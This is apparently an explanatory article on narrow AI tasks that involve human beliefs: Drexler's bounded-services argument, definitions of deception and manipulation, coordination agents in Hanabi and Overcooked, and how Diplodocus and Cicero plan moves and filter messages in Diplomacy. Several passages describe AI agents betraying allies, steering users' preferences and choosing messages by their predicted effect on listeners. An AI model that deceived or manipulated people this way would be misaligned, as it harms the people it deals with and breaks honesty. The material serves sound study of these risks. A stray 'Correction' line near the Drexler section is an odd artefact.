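# Narrow AI tasks that include human beliefs and behavior

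## What a bounded task is, and what changes when people are part of it

Many AI systems do one limited job. A route planner finds a route or a chess program picks a move, and then it stops. A *bounded task* has a fixed scope, limited resources and an end, and only results inside that scope count toward success.

Some bounded tasks involve what people believe, want or do. A program that plays a negotiation game has to account for what the other players believe. A recommender system, which picks the next video or post for a user, has to account for what that user likes, and a program that sets prices has to account for what customers will pay. A *human variable* is a fact about a person that figures in a task, such as a belief, a preference or a choice. A *human model* is any part of an AI system that predicts what people think, want or will do. AI safety researchers have long argued over whether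 a bounded task is safe, but they have mostly considered tasks that involve sentences, designs or chess pieces.

### Drexler's argument for bounded services

The engineer Eric Drexler makes the fullest case for the safety of bounded tasks in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report of about 200 pages for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report answers a worry that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, raised around 1990. He said that a machine with the narrow goal of playing the best possible chess could serve that goal by turning every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the point, arguing that a wide range of final goals would give an agent reason to preserve itself, protect its goals from change, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. Because of these *convergent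 instrumental goals*, a harmless-sounding objective might still produce a dangerous machine.

Drexler's reply relies on a condition in Bostrom's own account, that the agent's final goals "concern the future". Survival and spare resources are useful to a system only if it still has work to do. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, no matter how much intelligence it applies to the task. Drexler calls systems that perform such tasks services. In a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) writes that a service "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Drexler had used much the same words in a talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018).

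He uses translation as his running example because it separates the knowledge a task requires from the scope of its goal. A translator is a function from one string of text to another, and its task ends when it produces the output. To translate very well, a system would need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, because people write about all of them, so developers have strong reason to supply that knowledge. Google had already trained its system on tens of millions of sentence pairs. A system can therefore have a lot of knowledge about the world, including about people, and not need a plan that extends beyond the text it is translating.

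Drexler also argues that training that rewards speed and low resource use along with quality tends to remove whatever the task does not need. Just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, an efficient translator will never plan a vehicle's path. Stronger optimization should therefore narrow a system's behavior, provided that developers bound the objective in space, time and scope and penalize the system for the resources it uses and for unintended effects on people. Drexler considers these conditions natural for a service, but a developer who rewards only the result has not met them.

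Shah writes in his summary that a bounded service will lack the convergent goals unless they help with the task before the bound arrives. For example, gathering resources for ten minutes can be worthwhile in a task that lasts an hour. In the discussion below the summary, the researcher Wei Dai asked why a bound on a planning service would stop it from answering a request to cure cancer with a plan that kills everyone and includes deceiving anyone who might object. Shah conceded that the dangerous subgoals could reappear in the plan, one level up from the service that wrote it. He thought they would be easier to deal with there, but could not really say why. The bound limits the planner's own actions, but not the effects on people once someone carries out the plan.

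In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler repeats the core of his argument, that finishing an assignment on time and on budget is not an open-ended objective. He treats the remaining risks, including deception, as problems of engineering and governance. His argument about where a system's aims lead seems largely right for translators and theorem provers.

*Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "As an argument about where a system's aims lead, this holds up well for translators and theorem provers."*

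### From chess to Diplomacy

Chess also fits the argument, because a program that sacrifices a knight to win harms nobody. The knight has no interests, and the opponent loses only a game they agreed to play.

Diplomacy is also a board game with fixed rules and an end. Seven players each command a European power on the eve of the First World War. Between turns they talk in private, then they write their orders in secret and reveal them together. No rule enforces a promise, so if a player trusts an ally and leaves a border undefended, the ally can take the territory. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) use Diplomacy as an example of a game where manipulating people seems useful for winning, and they expect a strong AI player to understand coercion as well. Meta's program Cicero has played the game against people.

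The betrayal needs no resources from outside the game and no plan that extends beyond it. It relies on a person's trust, which is as much a part of the position as the armies are. People consent to being lied to by playing Diplomacy, so the harm is usually slight, but shoppers and social media users have not given that consent.

Drexler's argument from economy is that optimization strips out abilities a task does not need. But a Diplomacy player needs to know whom its ally trusts, so harder training should sharpen that knowledge rather than remove it. Drexler saw the danger in services that influence people. He mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included long conversations and supportive emotional relationships with users, and he expects "enormous scope for high-level AI systems to please the people they harm". He also warns that an adviser optimized for results has reason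 to manipulate its client into accepting the advice.

Whether such a system's aim stays inside the task is a separate question from whether the people inside the task are safe. A Diplomacy program that has no goals beyond the game is still unsafe for the other players if it lies to all six of them.

### Three ways people enter a task

Most of the systems covered here learn by *reinforcement learning*, or trial and reward. At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a *reward*, a number that measures success. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions, often a probability for each action in each state, written π(a | s). Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward over a number of steps called the *time horizon*. In *self-play*, the agent trains against or alongside copies of itself. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies,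 one per participant, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy, though the outcome need not be good for anyone.

Such a task may involve predicting people, which alone gives a system no reason to change them. A self-driving car predicts whether a pedestrian will step off the curb, and Drexler's list of useful predictive services includes modeling what an agent will do and whether people will approve of an outcome.

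People can also be part of the state that the agent's actions change. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a causal influence diagram, a graph of what affects what in a decision problem. A recommender observes the user's current state, chooses a post and receives a reward. The post also alters the user's next state, which affects later rewards. If the system maximizes the sum of rewards, it has an incentive to steer the user toward states that yield higher rewards. In doing so, it can change what the user wants, which is called a *preference shift*.

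Finally, the objective can be a measurement of people. Watch time, clicks and approval ratings are examples, and a chatbot built to persuade is scored on how much it changes people's beliefs.

These roles combine. Under a test that Carroll and colleagues take from the literature, an agent has an incentive to influence people if its actions can affect its reward through the human variable. Diplomacy meets this test even though it scores only territory, because an agent can gain territory by winning other players' trust. A good human model makes such influence easier. Even a system meant only to predict people can acquire the incentive if its outputs reach them, since predictable users are easier to keep engaged.

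The horizon, or the number of steps a system optimizes over, also matters. A recommender cannot addict a user in a single step, but one that optimizes over many steps can shift the user a little at a time. A system with a short horizon can still do harm, for example by showing a headline that provokes anger to get an immediate click.

Removing the path altogether would often defeat the system's purpose. Carroll and colleagues describe a program that orders mathematics exercises so that students learn more. The program has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless without that incentive.

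### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

If influence is not itself the problem, we need a way to tell acceptable influence from the rest. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) defines *persuasion* as supplying information, arguments or framings that the other party takes into its own reasoning. *Coercion* leaves that reasoning intact but narrows the other party's choices until only one acceptable option remains.

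Definitions of deception differ on whether it requires intent. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T holds a false belief about the proposition, and S does not believe it. S counts as intending to cause the decision if S would have been willing to act differently had the outcome it wanted been guaranteed anyway. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, do not require intent. They call a signal deceptive if the receiver forms a belief, true or false, that conflicts with the sender's own, and acts reasonably on it in a way that benefits or could benefit the sender.

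A workable middle course is to say that an agent *deceives* when it causes a false belief because that belief serves its objective. The word "because" excludes honest error without requiring a theory of machine minds. True statements can also deceive. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep a friend off a plane by talking about real recent crashes.

Manipulation is harder to pin down. Carroll and colleagues find four marks in the literature, and each is in dispute:

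- *Incentive.* Influencing the person raises the system's reward in training. But a system may never act on an incentive it has, and a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating text from the internet.
- *Intent.* The system behaves as if it were reasoning or planning about how the influence serves an objective. Nobody has an agreed way to measure this. Leaving it out, however, would count a single random action during training as manipulation. The law is split too: market manipulation requires intent in the United States and not in the United Kingdom.
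- *Covertness.* The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Few users understand a recommender, so on a loose reading almost everything it does is covert.
- *Harm.* The person would have been better off without the action. That calls for a baseline, and people change even when nobody manipulates them. Some influence that bypasses deliberation also looks beneficial, such as a default on an organ-donor form that raises registrations.

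Researchers disagree most sharply about whether manipulation must be covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. Carroll and colleagues also lean toward requiring covertness, arguing that a person who knows about the influence is persuaded if they assent and coerced if they do not. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns against tying the two too closely. The warning seems justified. A gambler may know exactly how a slot machine works on him, wish it did not, and keep playing. This is hardly persuasion, and it is not coercion in the usual sense because nobody has narrowed his options.

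Researchers also disagree on how the categories fit together. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation and distinguish manipulation from persuasion. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, also treat deception as a kind of manipulation, but they treat manipulation as the kind of persuasion that circumvents a person's capacity to reason. *Inter-Agent Influence* lists persuasion, deception and coercion side by side. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

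The choice has practical consequences, especially when assessing harm. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process, which occurs whenever a system tries to subvert someone's judgment, from harm in the outcome, which depends on whether the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. The European Union's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes, prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Such a rule would not cover a chatbot that tries to exploit its users and fails, though a developer testing the chatbot before release would want to know about the attempt.

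To compare systems as different as game players and pricing programs, it helps to define *manipulation* as influence that a system has an incentive to exert and that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment. This definition covers the slot machine but not the mathematics tutor, as long as the tutor teaches by explaining. It doesn't include harm, so the damage a system does can be measured separately.

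## Training agents to play alongside people in Hanabi, Overcooked and Diplomacy

Programs trained by self-play have beaten the best human players at chess, Go and poker, in some cases without learning from any human games. They didn't need a model of human behavior because these were two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In a balanced game of this kind, a program that plays its half of a Nash equilibrium will not lose on average against any opponent, and the opponent's mistakes can only help it.

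When two players share a score, a mistake by either one hurts both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares competitive and cooperative play using two small game trees. In the competitive tree, the program takes a branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 because the person errs. In the cooperative tree, the program chooses a branch worth 8 because it assumes its partner will make the best reply. The partner makes the other reply and the pair gets 1, the worst result available.

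Agents trained by self-play, meaning with copies of themselves, can also learn conventions that people don't use. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right if everyone does the same, and copies of one program will always agree on a side, but people may drive on the other. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colors and numbers so that the team can play its cards in the right order. A perfect game scores 25. Some self-play agents learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which a person would be unlikely to guess.

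*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed the game as a test for AI and set two tasks. One was self-play, which was probably easier, and the other was playing with unknown partners after only a few games together. Researchers call it *zero-shot coordination* when an agent cooperates well with a partner it has never trained with.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a game with ten levers. Nine are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two strangers each pick a lever without talking. If they pick the same one, they score its value, and otherwise they score nothing.

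A self-play agent controls both players and looks for the pair of policies with the highest joint payoff, J(π¹, π²). The nine levers with a payoff of 1 are equally good, and the random starting point of a training run determines which one it ends on. Two agents from separate runs therefore choose the same lever only one time in nine, for an expected payoff of 0.11. Self-play will never settle on the 0.9 lever, because both copies can get a higher payoff by choosing one of the other nine together.

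*Other-play* changes what the agent maximizes. Swapping the labels of the nine levers leaves the game unchanged. Let Φ be the set of all such relabelings. Other-play maximizes the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over relabelings φ drawn at random from Φ, so the agent trains with a partner that has the same policy but may have broken the tie differently.

Suppose the policy puts probability p on the odd lever. The shuffling spreads the remaining 1 − p evenly over the other nine, so the expected payoff is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9. This is 0.11 at p = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at p = 1, so other-play picks the odd lever. That pays 0.1 less than matching on one of the other levers, but it lets the agent cooperate with any stranger who reasons the same way.

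The colors in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them during training, a method called other-play. They trained twelve agents with each method they compared and tested the agents in pairs. Agents trained with a strong self-play method averaged 23.97 points when playing with themselves and 2.52 when playing with one another. Other-play raised the average between different agents to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable.

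Then 20 members of a board game club, none of them experts, played one game with an other-play bot and one with a leading self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 with copies trained from other random seeds, so a bot that plays well with such copies can still do poorly with people. The other-play bot's 15.75 was only a small improvement, since a bot that programmers had written by hand to suit human partners had already averaged about 15.

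*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes the original argument that other-play is optimal as informal. The bigger gap for human partners is probably the assumption that levers have no labels. A person facing a real row of levers might well take the leftmost and expect others to do the same, but other-play discards that information.

### Overcooked, with and without human data

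Carroll and colleagues took a more direct approach and collected data on people. They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, dish it up and serve it, as many times as they can. For each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people and trained a network to copy the players' moves, a method called *behavioral cloning* or imitation learning. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent with this imitator as its partner.

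Sixty people recruited online each played with one kind of agent. The agent that had trained with the imitator scored higher than the self-play agents in three of the kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation. In those last two kitchens, the imitator was a very poor model of people. Even a slightly wrong model of people can hurt performance, as when a planning program that relied on one got stuck in loops.

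The self-play agents' failures are of some interest for safety because the agents changed people's behavior without having a useful model of people or a plan to influence them. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they kept walking in one direction and bumping into the person until the person gave way. Human players worked out what the agent was going to do and adjusted to it, since the agent couldn't adjust to them. The researchers guess that these adjustments also explain why the gap narrowed with real people.

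Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) did without the recordings in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. Their method, *Fictitious Co-Play*, starts with 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random seeds. It saves a copy of each agent before training, halfway to its final score, and at the end of training. The different seeds lead to different conventions, and the copies vary in skill. A new agent then learns to play well with all 96 copies. Because the copies no longer learn, the new agent must adapt to them.

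The unskilled partners mattered most. When paired with a stand-in for a human player, agents trained with the full method averaged 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for agents trained without the earlier, unskilled versions of their partners. When paired with a partner that acted at random, they averaged 8.6 and 1.0 respectively. In a study with 114 people, each of whom played 20 one-minute games, teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with any rival agent, including one trained with an imitator using the 2019 method. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner.

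A Fictitious Co-Play agent adapts to its partner's moves but assumes that the partner wants what the score rewards. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup. The agent ignores this and adds onions to the tomatoes, making a soup that matches no order. Its practice partners had all played only for points. Strouse and colleagues had warned that their method does not guarantee a policy in line with a partner's preferences or welfare.

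### DORA and the trouble with seven players

Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition. In *no-press* Diplomacy, the version without messages, players can signal only through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbor's army. A support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports, so allies have to guess each other's orders.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA purely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game against top human players, it won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% in 13 games as France, the harder side. Theory predicts this success for self-play in two-player zero-sum games.

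In the full game, the players' scores add up to 100%, so seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. One DORA among six copies of a bot built on human data scored 11%, while one copy of that bot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. When two separately trained DORAs were tested together, one copy of either among six of the other scored between 3% and 8%. Each training run had apparently found its own equilibrium, in which outsiders did badly. The same problem occurs in the lever game, but full Diplomacy has more than 10²⁰ possible actions per turn.

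DORA later played 50 games against people and averaged 13%, ranking 32nd of 43 players. One expert who reviewed its games without knowing which agent had played them thought it had "a habit of annoying many players and doing badly as a result". Another noticed that it did not allow for vindictiveness. A player who has just lost territory may retaliate even when doing so is a poor move, and DORA had never played against anyone who did that.

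### Keeping a policy close to human play

In complex games, agents trained to imitate people tend to play worse than the people they copy, probably because they learn the habits of good players without the planning behind them. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) combines imitation with planning. Its algorithm, *piKL*, plans ahead for a high score, with a penalty for departing from an imitator's policy. That policy is called the *anchor policy*, written τ, and the penalty is a form of *human regularization*.

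Player i maximizes

u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ·KL(π_i‖τ_i)

Here u_i is the expected payoff, π_−i stands for the other players' policies, and λ sets the size of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/τ(a)), where the sum is over actions a. It measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the agent more often plays moves that people rarely make.

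To find the best policy, hold the other players fixed and let Q(a) be the expected payoff of action a. The agent then maximizes Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/τ(a)), with probabilities that sum to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so the quantity Q(a) − λ·log(π(a)/τ(a)) must be the same for every action. Solving for π gives

π_i(a) ∝ τ_i(a)·exp(Q_i(a)/λ)

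The agent starts from the human probabilities and raises those of moves with higher payoffs. The smaller λ is, the more strongly it favors those moves. If the human probability of a move is zero, the agent never plays it. In a real game the other players' policies are not fixed, so piKL repeats the calculation many times, updating each player's policy in response to what the others have done so far.

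Suppose the anchor gives "support" a probability of 0.8 and "attack" 0.2, and the moves have values of 0.5 and 0.6 respectively. The odds of attacking are then 0.25·exp(0.1/λ). The probability of attacking is 0.22 at λ = 1, slightly above the human rate of 0.2, and rises to 0.40 at λ = 0.1 and 0.9998 at λ = 0.01. The two moves are equally likely when λ is about 0.07. Lowering λ is therefore enough to change an agent that mostly supports into one that almost always attacks, with the same values and human data.

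Some regularization toward human play doesn't weaken an agent. In no-press Diplomacy, piKL at λ = 0.1 predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitator and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than unregularized planning and predicted human moves better. Developers who only want to win therefore have a reason to regularize lightly.

### Diplodocus

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, replaced the single λ with a probability distribution. In each round of planning, the program draws a λ for every player, so it treats the players as a mix of types, from people who follow habit to people who calculate. The researchers also used this planner with the same anchor throughout self-play training, because agents that started from human data and then trained freely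 had drifted away from human play.

The resulting agent, Diplodocus, models the other players with λs from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹, but after the opening turn it picks its own moves at λ = 10⁻⁴. Its own moves are then hardly regularized, while its model of the other players includes some heavy regularization. Meta's Cicero, which also sends messages, later used piKL to choose its moves.

In the tournament, 62 people played 200 games, each with six humans and one agent. Everyone was anonymous, and the players knew that one of the seven was an AI but not which. The organizers paid them by the hour to discourage collusion. Four agents played 50 games each:

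| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Regularized self-play, λ of 10⁻² or 10⁻¹ | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Regularized self-play, λ of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻¹ | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to an imitator | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The ranking covers everyone who played at least five games and corrects for the strength of the opposition. The results show that Diplodocus plays at expert level, and its lead over DORA is unlikely to be due to luck. But the first three scores have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot.

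Three experts also reviewed games from all four agents without knowing which was which. Each most wanted to cooperate with a version of Diplodocus, but they disagreed about which version. One admired Diplodocus-High for leaving weak allies alone when it could easily have taken their territory, while another would have liked working with it least. Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn. BRBot offered help to everybody while remaining ready to betray them, which one expert found a little duplicitous.

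*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied the same method to Hanabi, varying λ to imitate players of different skill. Its agent outscored human experts when each played with unfamiliar human partners.

### Hanabi and Overcooked in 2025

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues wondered whether self-play might do better if one agent had to work in any kitchen. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable Overcooked kitchens and trained an agent with copies of itself across them. With real people, it outscored agents that had trained with a population of partners in one kitchen, and participants rated it above every alternative as a partner. Varied kitchens seem to discourage arbitrary conventions much as varied partners do, without any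 human data, because a habit such as always using the top pot fails when the next kitchen has its pots somewhere else.

Hanabi gives a less tidy picture. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, used more than 147,000 games from an online Hanabi site to build artificial stand-ins for human players, by imitation followed by human-regularized self-play. Other researchers can test agents against these stand-ins but get only 3,079 of the human games to learn from. The first leaderboard gave these average scores out of 25:

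| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning (no human data) | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to an imitator | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Human-regularized self-play | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Plain self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the site's conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told only the state of the game | 5.43 | 14.38 |
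| Imitation alone | 2.12 | 3.31 |

Imitation alone predicted human players' next moves better than the other tested methods, but it was the worst partner. It copied people well in familiar positions but failed in new ones. Human-regularized self-play depends on the quality of the human data behind its anchor. It did poorly with two players when the anchor came from the small public dataset, although the stand-ins, built the same way from the full data, averaged 22.76.

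The language model DeepSeek-R1 ranked first in the three-player results without any training specific to Hanabi, though it played only 100 games, compared with 1,000 for the other methods. Much stronger language models have come out since, so its scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do. All these results also come from games with stand-ins for human players who had learned one site's conventions, and Dizdarević and colleagues leave testing with real people to future work.

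### What regularization buys for safety

The main benefit is predictability, because people can more easily work with an agent, or defend themselves against it, when it behaves in ways they have seen before. Jacob and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds of planning, the agent's divergence from the anchor is at most D/λ, where D is the largest possible payoff. In Diplomacy D is 1, so the cap is 10 when λ is 0.1. Diplodocus's λ of 10⁻⁴ raises the cap to 10,000, which excludes almost no behavior.

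An agent that always plays a particular move incurs a penalty of λ·log(1/τ), where τ is the move's probability under the anchor. At λ = 10⁻⁴, the penalty for a move that people would make once in a million times is 0.0014, or about a seventh of a percentage point of the final score. Almost any advantage outweighs that, so λ itself hardly restrains Diplodocus. The agent is also limited to considering at most 30 candidate moves per player on each turn, drawn from a network whose training kept it fairly close to human play.

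A larger λ would hold the agent closer to how people play Diplomacy, including how they bluff and betray their allies, because the anchor is a record of what human players did. The formula penalizes moves for being unusual and has no term for harm. If "attack" in the worked example means seizing an ally's territory, the penalty is very small because one player in five would do the same. The penalty for an honest but eccentric move is much larger.

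Familiar behavior can even make an agent more dangerous to the people playing against it. Diplodocus plans as if the other players believe it is an ordinary member of the population, then plays closer to the optimum than they expect. The players knew that there was an AI among them, but part of its advantage may still depend on their misjudging what they face. An agent that plays as strangely as DORA would at least have put them on their guard.

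The two reasons for regularizing also support different choices as λ grows. A developer who wants to win will raise λ only while that improves the score. Any further restraint lowers the score, and nothing in the game rewards a developer for accepting the loss.

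## How Cicero plans its moves and chooses its words

Diplodocus could signal to other players only through its orders. Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, plays full Diplomacy, so it also has to decide what to say and to whom. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe the program in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022).

The seven players negotiate in private, where their promises aren't binding, and then all move at once. Their armies and fleets compete for a map of 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centers, and anyone who gains 18 centers wins. A unit can hold its ground, move to a neighboring region or support another unit, including another player's. If two units with equal support try to enter the same region, usually neither gets in, so players rarely make progress without somebody's help. Cicero's games stopped at the end of the game year 1908 if nobody had won,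 and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of centers they held. A player with ten centers and six rivals with four each would get 51% of the score for 29% of the centers, so a player gains a lot by taking centers from a neighbor.

### Predicting the other players

Cicero's models of human players are trained on games from webDiplomacy.net, where people play Diplomacy online. The researchers obtained 125,261 games, of which 40,408 contained dialogue, totaling 12.9 million messages. They used these games to train a network to predict every player's orders from the board, the recent moves and one player's conversations. The network's predictions serve as Cicero's anchor policy, τ.

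A program that relied on imitation alone would be easy to fool. In the supplement to the same paper, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) describe a position in which the imitation network, playing England, gives a probability of about 94% to sending an army to Norway. Russia would much prefer that the army went to Belgium, and sends a message thanking England for agreeing to send it there. England never agreed, but the network now gives Belgium 85%. In the human games, people tend to send such thanks only after a real agreement, so the network treats the message as evidence of one.

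Planning corrects the mistake. Cicero runs a version of piKL, the regularized planning method from no-press Diplomacy, with one other player at a time. It uses only the conversation between the two of them, because the other players can't have read it. Each player has up to 35 candidate actions, where an action is a full set of orders for that player's units. Over 256 rounds of planning, the probability that England does what Russia wants falls, because doing so is bad for England. Cicero gives less weight to a promise when the player who made it would gain by breaking it, rather than using a separate lie detector for incoming messages.

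The payoffs come from a value function, a network that estimates each player's final score from the board and recent orders. It learned by self-play with human regularization. The practice games had no dialogue because generating it would have taken too much computation.

Bakhtin and colleagues show how a reply can change Cicero's plan. In their example, Cicero plays France and has proposed that England and France stop fighting. If England agrees and asks only that the French fleet pull back, Cicero puts the chance of an English retreat at 85%, withdraws the fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero puts the chance of an attack at about 90% and uses the fleet to attack Edinburgh. If England demands that France also move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but leaves the armies where they are, because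 moving them would leave it too exposed.

### The rule for Cicero's own move

Once it has predicted the other players' policies, π_−i, Cicero chooses the action a_i that maximizes

u_i(a_i, π_−i) + λ·log τ_i(a_i)

with λ = 0.003. Here u_i is Cicero's expected final score, on a scale where 1 is the whole score, and τ_i(a_i) is the probability that a person in Cicero's place would choose that action, given the board and the conversation. The second term favors moves that fit what the players have said to each other.

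Cicero's planning only slightly favors moves that a person would be likely to make. Suppose that after a friendly exchange, a person would support an ally as agreed 90% of the time and attack the ally 1% of the time. Keeping the agreement then earns a bonus of 0.003·log(90), or about 0.0135, over attacking. Cicero will attack if that raises its expected score by more than 1.35 percentage points, which is less than a tenth of an average player's score.

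Brown and colleagues report that the term made Cicero favor actions consistent with its dialogue when several actions had similar values. The small λ also lets Cicero depart from the most human-like move when that move is poor. Its λ is 30 times the one Diplodocus used for its own moves, so Cicero stays closer to human habits than Diplodocus did. When Cicero predicts other players' moves, it draws λ from six values that go up to 0.3, most of them larger than the 0.003 it uses for its own moves. It therefore predicts that people will act more consistently with their conversations than it does.

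### From a plan to a message

The same planning determines what Cicero talks about. It produces an *intent*, a set of planned actions for Cicero and the player it is addressing, covering the current turn and a short forecast of the next. The dialogue model, which has 2.7 billion parameters and was small even for a language model in 2022, takes the intent, the board and the conversation as input and writes a message that matches the intent. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the other player's help, Cicero might ask that player to support the move.

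To train such a model, the researchers needed human messages paired with the intents behind them, but the game records contained only messages and orders. A player's final orders are a poor guide to what a message meant, because the player may have been lying or changed plans later in the turn. The researchers therefore trained another network to predict orders from dialogue, after removing turns in which somebody had probably lied. To find these, they estimated how likely each turn was to be followed by one that began with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and they dropped the 5% of turns with the highest estimates.

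This network then labeled each message with its prediction of what both players would do next. Its input was the conversation up to that point plus two invented lines, in which the sender and the recipient each confirmed that they had entered their orders. On 194 messages that the researchers had labeled by hand, the predictions contained the right orders 97% of the time. The figure was 93% without the removal of suspected lies, and 77% without any of the refinements.

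Because of this procedure, the label describes what a message proposes, even if its sender went on to do something else. A false promise of support should carry the label "support", so the dialogue model learns to promise support when the plan is to give it. The developers wrote on Reddit, as MetaAI_Official, that during play Cicero always gives the model the action it intends to take. Expert players judged 93% of the model's unfiltered messages to be consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a version that was given the board but no intent. The test covered 126 situations that the same experts had picked as interesting.

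Cicero has more freedom with the listener's part of the intent, which is a suggestion. It first narrows the listener's actions to the likely ones, those at least a tenth as probable as the most probable action. An action has to pass this test in both the planner's forecast of what the listener will do and a second network's forecast of what a person would talk about at that point. From the remaining actions, Cicero picks the one with the highest expected score for itself.

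Suppose Italy has three possible actions. Both forecasts give them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 4%, and Cicero's expected scores if Italy takes them are 20%, 22% and 27%. The third would give Cicero the highest score but falls below the 5% cutoff, so Cicero proposes the second. The planner gives high probability to actions that are good for Italy, so many proposals benefit both sides. But Cicero doesn't separately consider Italy's score when it chooses between likely actions, so it will propose the one that is slightly better for itself even if the other would help Italy far more.

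### Filtering, and planning again

A separate network determines whether Cicero writes to a given player. It imitates the timing of people's messages and does not use the intent, though hand-written rules make Cicero more talkative than the average player. For example, Cicero wrote to everyone at the start of each turn in the first two years.

Candidate messages then go through several filters. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, and together they rejected 53% of messages in the live games. Another filter rejects a message if adding it to the conversation would lower the estimated probability of Cicero's intended action by too much. In calibration, this filter caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan, but it also removed 24% of the others. The 65% is a rough estimate because the calibration set had only 20 contradictory messages. Simpler rules block insults and repetition. They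 also block talk of time zones or earlier games, because Cicero had no information about either and tended to make things up.

Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and it plays its latest plan at the end of the turn. A promise can therefore match Cicero's plan when it is sent but not a minute later, which is one reason people dispute how honest the program was.

### The value filter

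Another filter, the *value filter*, selects messages by how the listener is likely to react. Bakhtin and colleagues added it because messages generated from Cicero's real plan may reveal to a neighbor which of its territories Cicero is about to attack.

To score a candidate message m, Cicero adds it to the conversation and computes a new anchor policy for the listener. It then runs piKL from that anchor to predict the listener's policy, written here as π_j^m. Leaving the other five players out of the notation, the value of the message is

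V(m) = u_i(a_i, π_j^m)

This is the expected score of Cicero's planned action if the listener responds to m as predicted. The planned action a_i is the same for every candidate message, so scores differ only because of the listener's predicted behavior. That prediction doesn't depend on a_i, because a real listener wouldn't know what Cicero was about to do.

Cicero samples eight messages and scores them all. If the best and worst scores are at least 0.007 apart, or differ by a factor of at least 1.1, it discards the bottom three and sends one of the other five at random. The researchers set these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time.

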